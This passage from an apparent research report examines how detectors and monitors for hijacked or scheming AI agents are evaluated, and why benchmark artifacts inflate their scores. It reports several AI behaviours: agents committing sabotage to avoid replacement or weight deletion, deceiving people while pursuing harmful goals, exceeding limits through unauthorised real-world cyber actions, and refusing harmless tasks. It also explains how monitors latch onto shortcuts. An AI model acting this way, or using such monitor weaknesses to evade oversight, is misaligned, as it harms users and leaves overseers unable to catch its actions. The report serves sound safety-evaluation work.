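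The standard AgentDrift split assigns traces to training and test sets at random, so the two sets share tasks, tools and nearly all of the fictional "worlds" of users, companies and contacts. Abbasi and colleagues also used AgentDrift's stricter split, in which the two sets share no tasks. They created two more kinds of split, one with no shared worlds and one that leaves a whole domain and all its tools out of training. As a control for the transfer test, they trained the same types of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on AgentDojo user tasks that were not in the training data.

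| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embedding | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequency | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

AlignmentCheck needed no training on either benchmark. With Llama 3.3 70B as its language model, it scored 0.856 on AgentDrift and 0.930 on AgentDojo.

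### Templates and attack phrases

The word-frequency model is the closest equivalent of SAD, the naive detector that did well on the 1999 data. At a threshold fixed in training, it caught 76% of the attacks in AgentDrift and raised no false alarms on 825 harmless traces. It could do this because each category of trace has its own template. Pinjari and Saint-Germain gave separate instructions for each category, with a single worked example, to the model that generated the traces, which tended to repeat itself. The string "2026", for instance, occurs in 74% of the ordinary training traces and 85% of those with a failed attack, but in only 5% of the successful attacks and none of the hard negatives.

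Deleting such strings doesn't help much. When Abbasi and colleagues removed all digits, or masked the names in the traces, the model's AUROC changed by at most 0.001, because many other words carried the same information. The attack detector for CIC-IDS-2017 similarly kept its score without the TTL.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain had measured some of these regularities themselves. About 29% of the planted instructions include an address in the same made-up internet domain, and three quarters of the hard negatives mention $5,000. A simple lookup, which finds a training trace from the same fictional world and copies its category, classifies 86% of the test traces correctly, compared with 56% for always guessing the more common category. They nevertheless concluded that keyword shortcuts could not solve the benchmark, because a deliberately crude baseline had reached an AUROC of only 0.734.

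That baseline used six hand-picked features, one of them a count of suspicious terms from a list of 26. But the hard negatives contain such terms more often (97%) than the successful attacks (71%). The word-frequency model learned its vocabulary from the training data, so it could use words that nobody would think suspicious, such as a year. The 0.734 shows only that those six features were not enough, which doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

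The same researchers had already published a detector for this benchmark in *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026). They reported an F1 of 0.983 and found the exact step where the planted instruction entered in 98.7% of the attacked traces. They tested the detector on tasks absent from training and state that the result establishes nothing about other generators or real traffic. They also argue that fictional identities cannot explain how well it locates the attack within a trace, but position might explain some of it. In 2,850 of the 3,136 traces where the agent stays hijacked to the end, the planted text arrives at the third step, and in nearly all the other attacks it arrives at the second. A model trained to detect the template could often pick the right step without using the content of the instruction.

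Abbasi and colleagues could not test DriftNet because its code and weights were not public, so their step-embedding model is a reconstruction of it. The reconstruction's score fell from 0.998 on AgentDrift to 0.481 on AgentDojo.

AgentDojo has a simpler shortcut. Its attacks use a handful of fixed wordings, and at least one of five phrases occurs in 99.6% of the compromised runs and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that raises an alarm whenever one of these phrases appears has an AUROC of 0.998, with no training and no information about what the agent did. The phrases also occur in 94.7% of the runs where the attack failed, so the rule detects this benchmark's planted text whether or not the agent obeyed it. An alarm for attempted attacks could be useful, but this one would work only against attackers who use the benchmark's phrases.

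*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) also found shortcuts in AgentDojo, using a different type of monitor called a probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, and developers use probes as first filters for injected text because they need little compute. In the usual evaluation, the positive examples are moments just after the agent has read planted text, and the negative examples are other moments from the same attacked runs. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers, such as the step count and the length of the latest tool reply, and it scored 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the activations or the wording of the text.

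Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the planted text. The seven-number classifier's score fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The probes' median score fell less, from 0.99 to 0.87 in applications they had been trained on, so they had also learned something about the injection itself. But at the default threshold they flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of harmless notices formatted like attacks. Training on such cases removed much of the shortcut and cut these rates to 17% and 11%. In new applications the retrained probes also raised few false alarms, but they caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, while the original probes caught 95%.

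A smaller study of web-browsing agents suggests a similar problem. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to recognise screenshots with a malicious banner, and it distinguished them from clean pages with an AUC of 0.998. When they replaced the banner's message with gibberish of the same length, they could not show that the probe scored the malicious banners higher than the gibberish ones. With only 20 test cases of each kind, they also could not establish that it treated the two alike.

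### Why a failed transfer is hard to interpret

The within-AgentDojo results show that the runs contain usable differences between compromised and harmless traces. Without those results, chance performance on AgentDojo might simply mean that the features were useless there. Weak features are still part of the explanation for the weaker detectors. Abbasi and colleagues treated an AUROC of 0.80 as reasonable detection. Even when trained on AgentDojo, the behaviour model fell below that level, and the combined model missed it by 0.003.

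The gap between the last two columns of the table doesn't measure how much real ability was lost in transfer. The word-frequency model's 0.996 within AgentDojo comes largely from the fixed phrases, and the step-embedding model also reads the text that contains them. The other three detectors cannot read the phrases, but they may have learned what particular attacks look like. Their scores within AgentDojo fell to between 0.645 and 0.719 when they were tested on attacker goals absent from training. These lower scores are much closer to chance, and they are a better estimate of what the three detectors could learn from the runs.

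Counting the 4,987 failed attacks as harmless raises the AgentDrift-trained detectors' scores from about 0.5 to between 0.57 and 0.65. GPT-4o produced 81% of the compromised runs, but the combined model still scored only 0.486 after adjustment for this.

The benchmarks differ in many ways, including their tools, how the attacks were constructed, what counts as a compromised run and where the traces came from, so Abbasi and colleagues can't say which difference causes the failure. They also tested only one pair of benchmarks in one direction, and completed their rules for interpreting the transfer results after they knew those results.

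Training on several sources seems to make the problem milder. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. For one model, AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Recognizing the source helps a detector a good deal because 11 of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. Fomin studied single prompts rather than agent traces, so the smaller drop may also reflect an easier task.

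AlignmentCheck's score of 0.930 is the best evidence that a detector can work on AgentDojo without being trained on it. It scored 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama. It flagged only 6% of the failed attacks with Claude and 21% with Llama, so both versions mostly distinguished attempts from successful hijacks. This fits the explanation that AlignmentCheck compares the agent's actions with the user's request, which still makes sense when the templates change.

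Still, the result probably overstates AlignmentCheck's performance somewhat. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it for that benchmark. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck did slightly worse than the combined model, even though a Llama 3.3 model had also generated the traces. A good ranking doesn't guarantee useful alarms either. If 2% of sessions were attacks, most alarms from the Llama version would be false.

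### When the tools are new

Organisations keep adding tools to their agents, as new addresses kept appearing on the university network that Mahoney and Chan recorded. Abbasi and colleagues measure this with tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test set whose tool also occurs in the training set:

coverage = calls to tools seen in training / all calls in the test set.

Coverage is 100% in AgentDrift's standard split. It stays there when the tasks are new, because all tasks in a domain use the same set of tools. It drops to zero when a whole domain is missing from training, since no two domains share a tool. It is 7.5% for the transfer to AgentDojo.

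To isolate the effect, the researchers kept the standard test traces and hid the names of a growing share of the tools. With every tool known, the sequence model came first (0.936), followed by the combined model (0.879) and the behaviour model (0.830). With every tool hidden, the order reversed. The behaviour model, which never uses tool names, stayed at 0.830, while the combined model fell to 0.787 and the sequence model to 0.674. The rankings reversed somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage. An organisation that chose the best detector on the standard test could therefore end up with the worst one if most of its tools were new.

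The combined model shows why this happens. It adds up a weighted score for the tool counts, a weighted score for behaviour and a constant:

score = *w*<sub>A</sub> · *z*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub> · *z*<sub>B</sub> + *b*,

where *z*<sub>A</sub> contains the standardised tool counts and *z*<sub>B</sub> the standardised behaviour features. If a trace contains only unknown tools, every tool count is zero. The first term is then the same for all such traces and no longer affects their ranking. The ranking depends on *w*<sub>B</sub> alone, but the model fitted those weights to work together with the tool counts, and on their own they do worse than the weights of the simple behaviour model.

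The first term, however, added 1.65 to 1.90 to every score in the held-out domains, which multiplies the model's estimated odds of an attack by between five and seven. Harmless traces with unfamiliar tools therefore look like attacks. When all the tools were hidden in the standard test, the combined model's false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%. The combined model raised alarms at new tools much as SAD did at new addresses. SAD was designed to react to anything new, but the combined model did so because of how its missing inputs happened to be coded.

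The sequence model represents every unknown tool by one special symbol. This symbol never occurs in the training data, so the model never learns how to handle it. The remedy is to replace a random fifth of the tool names with the symbol during training. The model then scored 0.943 with every tool known and 0.794 with none known, and its false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%. The change did not worsen results on the standard test, so developers have little reason to leave it out.

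New tools explain at most part of the failure on AgentDojo. The step-embedding model and the word-frequency model treat a new tool name as ordinary text, and both had AUROCs of at least 0.90 on AgentDrift domains that were missing from their training data, but they fell to chance on AgentDojo. The held-out domains had new tools but came from the same generator, so the models could still rely on its templates. A test on a new domain can miss a generator artifact, just as testing on held-out data from the same network missed the TTL artifact.

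The reversal may be less common outside AgentDrift, whose domains share no tools. When Abbasi and colleagues left out one AgentDojo application at a time, the combined model did not consistently do worse than the behaviour model. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) did find a strong dependence on tool names in AgentDojo. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, they built a lookup table that labels each step of a run according to whether its tool was usually involved in unsafe steps in training. The table's F1 was 0.901 when training and test data covered the same applications and 0.495 when one application was missing from training. Only 17% of the steps used a tool that also occurred in another application.

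### What published evaluations test

Abbasi and colleagues also examined eleven published evaluations of detectors for hijacked or malfunctioning agents. Six report no test on a second benchmark or source, and the other five report one only in part. One of the five applied its detector to outside data that contained no harmless traces, so it could measure detections but not false alarms. Two others took harmless and hostile traces from different sources, which could let a detector learn the source instead of the attack. Similarly, the attacks and ordinary traffic in CIC-IDS-2017 came from different machines. The audit was not a systematic review and may have missed relevant work. It shows that most of the published scores lack a check, but because the researchers did not rerun the detectors, it does not show that the scores are wrong.

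One of the eleven, *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026), examined closely how the split affects the score. It studied a detector called MCPShield on 4,402 sessions from a benchmark with 80 tasks. A random split puts sessions of the same task in both training and test data, while a task-separated split keeps all sessions of a task in one or the other.

| Information available to MCPShield | AUROC, random split | AUROC, task-separated split |
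| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool names, a code for the arguments, reply length | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of the arguments and replies | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Zavrak attributes the difference to memorisation. Each task uses its own small set of tools, so a detector can learn which tool patterns were attacks in training and recognise them when the same task returns. Text helps more with new tasks because most attacks in this benchmark change what the agent sends or receives, but not which tools it uses. Zavrak contrasts this with network intrusion detection, where records of who contacted whom can reveal an attack even without the content.

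The size of the gap is uncertain because Zavrak repeated each test with only three random seeds, and the score of a model using the same limited information varied by about 0.1 between seeds on the task-separated split. Even the 0.891 may be too high. The harmless sessions came from eight language models and all the attacks from one, so a monitor could tell them apart by recognizing which model wrote the text. A check using tool names and reply lengths found no sign of this, but it could not rule out differences in writing style.

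On AgentDrift, by contrast, separating the tasks made no measurable difference to the detectors' scores. A model that used only tool counts scored 0.777 on the standard split and 0.788 on new tasks. AgentDrift's tasks share their tools, so new tasks don't bring new tools. A task-separated split is therefore nearly worthless as a check on AgentDrift, though it can be useful on another benchmark. Evaluators need to know how a benchmark's data were made to tell whether the split will help.

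### How far the DARPA comparison goes

In both cases, the data's makers produced the attacks and the harmless activity in different ways, and the detectors picked up the difference. This made the detectors look better than they were, and a simple program was enough to expose the problem. The prediction that monitor tests would inherit generator artifacts has held for these two benchmarks.

The comparison is weaker for performance in use. Mahoney and Chan mixed the simulated attacks with real traffic, and their detectors kept between a quarter and a half of their detections. No one has done the equivalent with AgentDrift. AgentDojo's runs come from real models, but its tools, tasks and attacks are artificial, so a score of 0.5 there doesn't predict 0.5 in a company's own logs. The AgentDojo score does show that 0.999 on AgentDrift is no evidence that a detector would work elsewhere.

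It is also harder to decide which detections are legitimate in agent evaluations. A detector should react to a planted instruction because the instruction is the attack, whereas an attacker's TTL has nothing to do with the attack. But detectors can learn a few fixed phrases instead of what makes an instruction illegitimate, and the attacker controls some of the cues.

AlignmentCheck resembles the signature detectors of 1999, which Mahoney and Chan expected to suffer less from benchmark artifacts because they do not model the background traffic. A monitor that has not been fitted to a benchmark can't have learned templates from it, but may still react to the format. Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 64 AgentDojo steps and changed the wording of the tags around the planted text, or replaced the tool names with meaningless ones. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the monitor, the new tags lowered the share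 of blocked steps by 8 percentage points, and the meaningless names raised it by 11. Haiku still blocked every unsafe step, so the changes affected only false alarms. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the differences were 0 and 1 point. Artifacts can thus distort the score of a monitor that nobody trained on the benchmark, but much less than that of a trained detector, and not for every model.

### Agents that intend harm themselves

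Control evaluations, which treat the agent itself as hostile, avoid some of the shortcuts described above. If the agent needs no outside instruction, its trace contains no planted text for a rule based on attack phrases to match. But the evaluator still has to obtain harmful traces, and these may differ from honest ones in ways unrelated to harm.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger found such a difference in LinuxArena, which tests safeguards for agents that work in live software environments. They ranked 176 attack traces and 400 honest ones from its public sample by the average length of the agent's commands. Shorter commands indicated an attack, with an AUROC of 0.91. This may partly reflect who produced the traces. In the part of the sample with comparable monitor scores, people devised the attacks, while a Claude model produced the honest traces.

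LinuxArena's own monitor, a prompted Claude Opus 4.6, used more than command length. Among traces with commands of similar length, it still scored 0.896, compared with 0.607 for length. A monitor in a control evaluation could use this shortcut, but there is no evidence that this one relied on it. A classifier trained on the same traces would be more likely to rely on it.

There is also some direct evidence that monitors can transfer in this setting. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, generated 2,000 synthetic traces, half of which showed an agent deceiving people while it pursued a harmful goal. They used these traces only to choose and improve their monitors' prompts. They then tested the monitors on 7,500 runs in which agents executed real code in sandboxes. In half of these runs, programs had confirmed that the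 harmful side task succeeded.

Unlike the detectors trained on AgentDrift, the monitors picked up a useful signal in the new environments. Simply comparing candidate prompts worked as well as heavier optimisation, which led to overfitting. This suggests that the danger grows with the amount of fitting to synthetic data, and that a prompted monitor can tolerate a little fitting. However, Storf and colleagues had told the agents which harmful task to carry out, and they excluded the roughly 49% of those runs in which the agent did not complete it. An agent with its own aims could choose a different kind of harm and hide it in ways that appear in neither the synthetic traces nor the test runs.

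## Environments simpler than the ones they stand for

A benchmark can mislead even without generator artifacts, because its environment may lack things that a detector or an agent would meet in use. John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University raised this objection to the DARPA evaluations in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000). He relied on what Lincoln Laboratory had published, mostly about the 1998 round, and asked whether it gave any reason to trust the data.

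### Background traffic that nobody had validated

McHugh described intrusion detection as the search for a signal (the attacks) in noise (the background activity). False alarms come entirely from the noise, so a measured false-alarm rate is only as reliable as the background traffic used to measure it.

The laboratory had claimed that its artificial traffic resembled traffic at Air Force bases. The measures of similarity McHugh could find concerned the wording of e-mails and how often users ran various Unix programs. He found no evidence that a detector would raise about as many false alarms on the artificial traffic as on real traffic. The laboratory's calibration against the Air Force's keyword detector covers only that detector.

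Real traffic also contains many odd but harmless packets. McHugh cited earlier measurements of these, such as fragments of packets marked "don't fragment" and data that changes when a computer resends it. Badly written network software on ordinary PCs can also set off a storm of packets that looks just like a flooding attack. As far as McHugh could tell, the laboratory had not considered including such packets, so the test could not show whether a detector would raise false alarms on them.

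The simulated network also carried very little traffic. McHugh calculated average rates of 8.8, 9.9, 34.0 and 51.4 kilobits a second for four days of the training data, two with small files and two with large ones. The simulated base was supposed to have hundreds of workstations. A single building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged about 500 kilobits a second.

McHugh expected false alarms to increase in proportion to traffic if the mix of traffic stayed the same. On that assumption, a detector that raised ten false alarms a day at 51 kilobits a second would raise about 100 at the university building's rate, and one that raised ten at 9 kilobits a second would raise more than 550. Four days of traffic from one building are too little data for a reliable correction factor, but a detector that met the ten-a-day limit at these low rates could clearly exceed it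 on a busier network.

### Few targets on a flat network

A single machine generated all of the simulated base's background traffic. The base's internal network was flat, with no subdivisions. This prevented the laboratory from running the *Smurf* flooding attack directly, which is probably why it used an imitation. McHugh doubted that real bases had such networks. He also noted that a detector that tracks every connection is less likely to run out of memory with so few machines to follow.

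The attacks were concentrated on a few machines. One received 45 of the attacks in the 1998 test data, and two others received another 40. Most of the simulated machines were never attacked, except by probes and scans. A developer who noticed this during the training weeks could have set a detector to ignore the other machines, which would have reduced its false alarms without making it better at recognising attacks. McHugh did not accuse any participant of doing this, but he thought it would have been easy and within the letter of the rules. He also criticised the mix of attacks and the scoring, which could distort results even on a perfectly realistic network.

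McHugh's answer to whether the simplifications mattered was "Perhaps and perhaps not." Many good experiments use contrived conditions, usually to control for factors that would confuse the result. But he held that the experimenter has to show that the artificial environment did not affect the outcome. Experimenters usually do this with a small pilot study, and he found no sign of one. He also suggested that the laboratory could have looked for faults in the data by running some commercial detectors on it before giving it to the research groups.

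McHugh made no comparison with real traffic, so he could not show that the results were wrong. Mahoney and Chan's comparison later supported his suspicion. By his standard, the makers of an agent benchmark should offer some evidence, beyond the sandbox's realistic appearance, that agents and monitors behave in it roughly as they would outside it.

### What a deterministic sandbox leaves out

In a deterministic sandbox, the current state and the agent's action determine the next state and the sandbox's reply, so two agents that take the same actions see the same things. An agent's behavior may still vary from run to run, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

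The simplest sandboxes contain no other users, so nobody edits a file while the agent is working on it, answers its message or asks what it is doing. Nothing changes on its own either. On real services, search results change order, prices depend on the session and response times vary. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), which argues for giving agents deterministic interfaces, treats these variations as design faults that make a service hostile to agents. That may be a good reason to build better services, but agents will have to use the existing ones in the meantime, and a safety test should reflect that.

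Permissions are usually clearer in a sandbox too. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates test scenarios automatically, gives each simulated tool a role in advance, such as observing, acting safely or crossing a boundary, so a program can easily score the run. In an office, whether an agent may use a shared account or change a colleague's spreadsheet can depend on an unwritten custom. An agent that respects every labelled boundary might still judge such cases badly.

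Tools in a sandbox also tend to work reliably, though a benchmark can make them fail. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) injects five families of faults into its tools and replays them identically for every agent. The paper still describes the benchmark as synthetic, says that it doesn't cover the full range of production tools, and recommends using it alongside tests on live systems.

Tool failures can also lead monitors to raise false alarms. An agent whose tool has failed may repeat the call several times, guess at another address or look for a different way in. A monitor could easily mistake this for an attack, which makes it the closest equivalent in agent work to McHugh's harmless but odd packets. If the harmless traces in a monitor test come from a sandbox where everything works, the test will probably understate the monitor's false-alarm rate. This is a prediction from intrusion detection research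 and not a measured result.

Designers can add most of these features one at a time, but only if they think of them. *Grounded Scaling* calls this limit an "ontology cap", meaning that a simulation can produce only the kinds of state its designers anticipated, while real environments keep producing failures and combinations that nobody foresaw.

### Replies written before the test

OASIS, a benchmark that tests whether agents refuse harmful requests, shows this limit. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built it for *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* from 435 tasks, 375 of them harmful. The harmful tasks differ in how many tool calls they need and how well they conceal their purpose. The agent can use 53 general-purpose tools, including web search, a terminal and e-mail.

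Instead of running tools, the sandbox returns outputs that Ma and colleagues prepared for each task and refined by hand. During a run, it loads the outputs for that task and picks one by matching it to the agent's query. It keeps earlier outputs so that later calls can build on them. Even if an agent asks an unexpected question, it can learn only what someone wrote in advance.

In one task, a user wants the agent to install monitoring software, read a junior developer's posts, look for signs of burnout and then e-mail outside recruiters. The sandbox supplied five posts and a list of contacts, and one agent completed all six steps, e-mailing two simulated recruiters. The benchmark marks two of the steps, installing the software and sending the e-mails, as harmful.

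OASIS measures the severity of a failure as the share of harmful steps that the agent carries out:

harm progression = harmful steps carried out / all harmful steps in the task.

This run gets the maximum score of 1 (2/2). In a real company, the installation might have needed an administrator's approval, the developer might have noticed the software, or a recruiter might have replied and asked who was writing. The score shows that the agent went along with the plan, but it is a poor estimate of how much harm the agent would have done.

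Ma and colleagues also compared two versions of the test, which gives some idea of how much a simplification can change the result. The agent chooses its own tools in the version they call realistic, while in the idealised version it receives the correct tool for each step and only has to fill in the details. Both versions use the same prepared replies, so "realistic" refers only to the choice of tools.

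| Model | Harmful tasks refused when the agent chooses its tools | Harmful tasks refused when it receives them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 91% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27% | 70% |

All eight models tested refused harmful tasks more often in the idealised version, where they did not have to choose tools. Their average refusal rate rose from 53% to 76%, so a benchmark built that way would have made them look considerably safer. Part of the increase may be general caution, because some models also refused harmless tasks more often. GPT-5-Mini refused 35% of them, up from 10%.

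Ma and colleagues think that planning competes with safety, because an agent choosing tools pays less attention to what the task is for. The models could recognise the danger when asked before each harmful task whether it involved potential harm, putting the probability above 99%. But the idealised version also names the next tool in a harmful plan, which might make the plan more obvious. The comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of having less to plan.

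### Errors in both directions

Harder tasks don't always reveal more misbehaviour. Several models in OASIS, including DeepSeek-V3.1, refused more often on the longest tasks than on the shortest. Ma and colleagues attribute this to agents that could not manage the plan, whose failures looked like refusals. Li and colleagues, who call this effect "security by incompetence", expect simple environments to give increasingly optimistic results as agents become more capable.

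Their main example compares OpenAgentSafety, which runs real tools in containers and reports unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of cases, with ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools and the failure rate is 23.9%. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the 23.9% is for the safest agent in ToolEmu and is more fairly compared with the 50%.

Google DeepMind's *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) found a change in the opposite direction. The researchers tested Gemini models in 17 simulated work scenarios that gave the agent a reason to commit sabotage. Another model, the auditor, simulated the agent's surroundings during each run. The agents misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs. When the researchers made the environments more realistic and removed nudges towards misbehaviour, the rates tended to fall close to zero.

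The team's summary, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, describes two main causes. Sometimes the model treated the scenario as fiction and played a rogue AI. At other times it pursued its goal too hard and ignored limits that the user had only implied. The rate also rose to as much as 8% when the auditor tried to provoke the agent.

In one scenario, the agent had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. The agent committed sabotage in 6.2% of runs. When one sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was removed, the rate fell to 0.2%. It fell further when the agent was no longer described as "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment".

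Gram and the survey by Li and colleagues can both be right, because they use different senses of realism. In the survey, a realistic environment has working tools, which let a competent agent do more damage. In Gram's spreadsheet scenario, the researchers removed a provocation that few real users would write, and with it the agent's reason to misbehave. Gram therefore doesn't show that adding colleagues, faulty tools or unclear permissions would lower the rate of misbehaviour. Its headline result also combines greater realism with fewer nudges, so it doesn't isolate the effect of realism. A more convincing scenario may also change whether the agent recognises a test.

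The problem arises in tests of attack ability that use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where people, and now AI agents, practise attacks. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

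But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which might have given a real team time to notice it and stop it. Earlier in 2026, the AI Security Institute called its ranges easier targets than real networks because they lacked active defenders and defensive tools and didn't penalise actions that would set off alerts. An agent in such a range has no reason to hide its activity, so its success shows little about whether it could avoid detection.

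Because the ranges have no defenders, the results probably overstate what the models could do to a well-guarded company. Other features of a range can make results understate it. When the institute tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Results were still improving at that limit, and the institute expected them to improve further with a higher one.

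Zero Energy also shows that the ontology cap isn't absolute. The institute's earlier ranges led the attacker along a chain of planted weaknesses. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no deliberate way in, but the models found routes its builders had not intended. A network of hosts and services has much more room than a set of prepared replies for mistakes that its builders never noticed.

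Evaluators can often predict the direction of the error by asking how the missing feature would affect the agent. Leaving out things that would hinder it, such as defenders, approval steps and suspicious colleagues, exaggerates the danger. The agent looks safer than it is when the sandbox lacks things it could exploit, such as valuable data, careless colleagues and accounts with too many rights. Many real features can both hinder and help. For example, a second user might stop the agent, or might have left a password where the agent can find it.

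### The case for a fixed environment

If realism were the only aim, evaluators would test agents on live systems. One reason not to is that they want to compare models. Suppose two agents do the same task on a live service and one misbehaves more often. Then roughly

observed difference = difference between the models + difference between the conditions they met.

A fixed environment removes the second term. This matters more for agents than for systems that only answer questions, because a small difference at one step changes what the agent sees at every later step. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives web research as an example. In the benchmark BrowseComp, agents search the live web, so an agent may answer wrongly because a page has disappeared. BrowseComp-Plus gives every agent the same fixed collection of documents.

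Repeatability also helps researchers find causes. The Gram team couldn't easily tell why an agent had misbehaved while the auditor was improvising the agent's surroundings. They had another AI agent rebuild some of the scenarios as static environments, check that the misbehaviour recurred, and then change one thing at a time. This way, they learned how much the sentence about wiping the weights mattered. On a live system, they would have had to separate that sentence's effect from everything else that changed between runs.

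Containment is another reason to simplify a test environment, because some tests shouldn't run where a failure can reach outsiders. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests in which agents had open access to the internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into public open-source software. The institute knew of no resulting harm.

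Zhu and colleagues compare a fixed test to a wind tunnel. Engineers put two wings in the same airflow to find out which has less drag, but they don't assume the measured drag will hold on every flight. Zhu and colleagues respond to the objection that sandboxes sacrifice realism by arguing that evaluators need both controlled and live tests, which are used to answer different questions.

That reply is right but incomplete, because testing two models under the same conditions doesn't guarantee that the difference between them will be the same elsewhere. McHugh quoted a warning about this from Stephen Moshier, an early researcher in wordspotting, the detection of chosen words in recorded speech. Researchers in that field used shared recordings mainly to compare methods. Moshier found the comparisons "generally invalid" because a different set of recordings changed the outcome. The results became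 stable only when the database was much larger.

Li and colleagues found something similar when they ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks. The benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed no better than chance, with a Kendall's *W* of 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on a test of harmful requests and the safest on AgentDojo's prompt injections.

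This is weaker evidence against fixed environments than it seems. The benchmarks test different risks, and a model may well resist one but not another. One of the four benchmarks could hardly rank the models, since ten of the eleven with complete results scored zero on it. Within AgentDojo, where the risk stayed the same, the rankings agreed well across four simulated workplaces (pairwise correlations of 0.76 to 0.92). Rankings can therefore stay similar when the tools and tasks change, at least when the same people built all the environments and used the same kind of attack.

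### Which claims a fixed environment supports

| Claim | Support from one fixed environment |
| --- | --- |
| Model A misbehaved less often than model B on these tasks | Strong, given enough runs |
| Removing one sentence lowered the rate of misbehaviour here | Strong, if nothing else changed |
| The agent can carry out this attack under these conditions | Strong, even from a single success |
| Model A will also be safer with other tools and users | Weak until a test varies them |
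| The attack would work against a defended network | Weak if the range has no defenders |
| The agent will misbehave in 2% of real sessions | None without evidence linking the two settings |
| The agent will never do this in real use | None |

The claims with strong support are about the test itself, and a developer can use them to choose between two versions of a model or to check whether a prompt change helped. Zero Energy established that the two models could break into a hardened, undefended network without human help, and the lack of defenders doesn't undermine that finding.

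Rates are harder to apply to real use. Anthropic says its simulated audits are informative about real use only if a similar situation could arise in deployment and the model behaves in the audit as it would outside it. Even then, the rate in deployment also depends on how often the situation arises. Gram's rate of 2% to 3% is an average over 17 scenarios that its designers chose because they tempt an agent to commit sabotage, so it isn't a forecast for ordinary work, where such temptations may be rare.

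An evaluator can support a broader claim and still control the test conditions by running the same agent in several fixed environments. One might add tool faults, another a second user who changes files, and a third a defender who responds to alerts. Zhu and colleagues recommend declaring the conditions beforehand and reporting the range of scores across them. They concede that no finite set of conditions can establish how a system will behave in every deployment, and that applying their argument to safety evaluations needs further study. For a safety test, the highest rate of misbehaviour in that range may matter more than the average, because an attacker or an agent with harmful aims could wait for the conditions that produce it.

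## Rare attacks, false alarms and rare misbehaviour

A monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are true, depends partly on how common attacks are. Attacks are usually far more common in tests than in real use, so a realistic test environment isn't enough to show how useful the monitor's alarms will be.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a monitor checks *N* sessions, of which a share *π* are attacks. It detects a share *d* of the attacks and raises false alarms on a share *f* of the harmless sessions. It therefore raises *Nπd* true alarms and *N*(1 − *π*)*f* false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives

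precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

This is a case of Bayes' rule. The same relation is easier to use as a ratio:

true alarms / false alarms = *π*/(1 − *π*) × *d*/*f*.

A test can measure *d*/*f*, but *π* depends on where the monitor is used. The detector in the earlier example of 10,000 sessions had a precision of 23% because only 0.2% of the sessions were attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 75%.

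People often ignore *π*, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, testing 10,000 people flags about one sick person and 100 healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

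Axelsson then considered a small network with a few tens of workstations, which might produce a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day that affect ten records each, so *π* is 20 in a million. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000,

precision = 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67.

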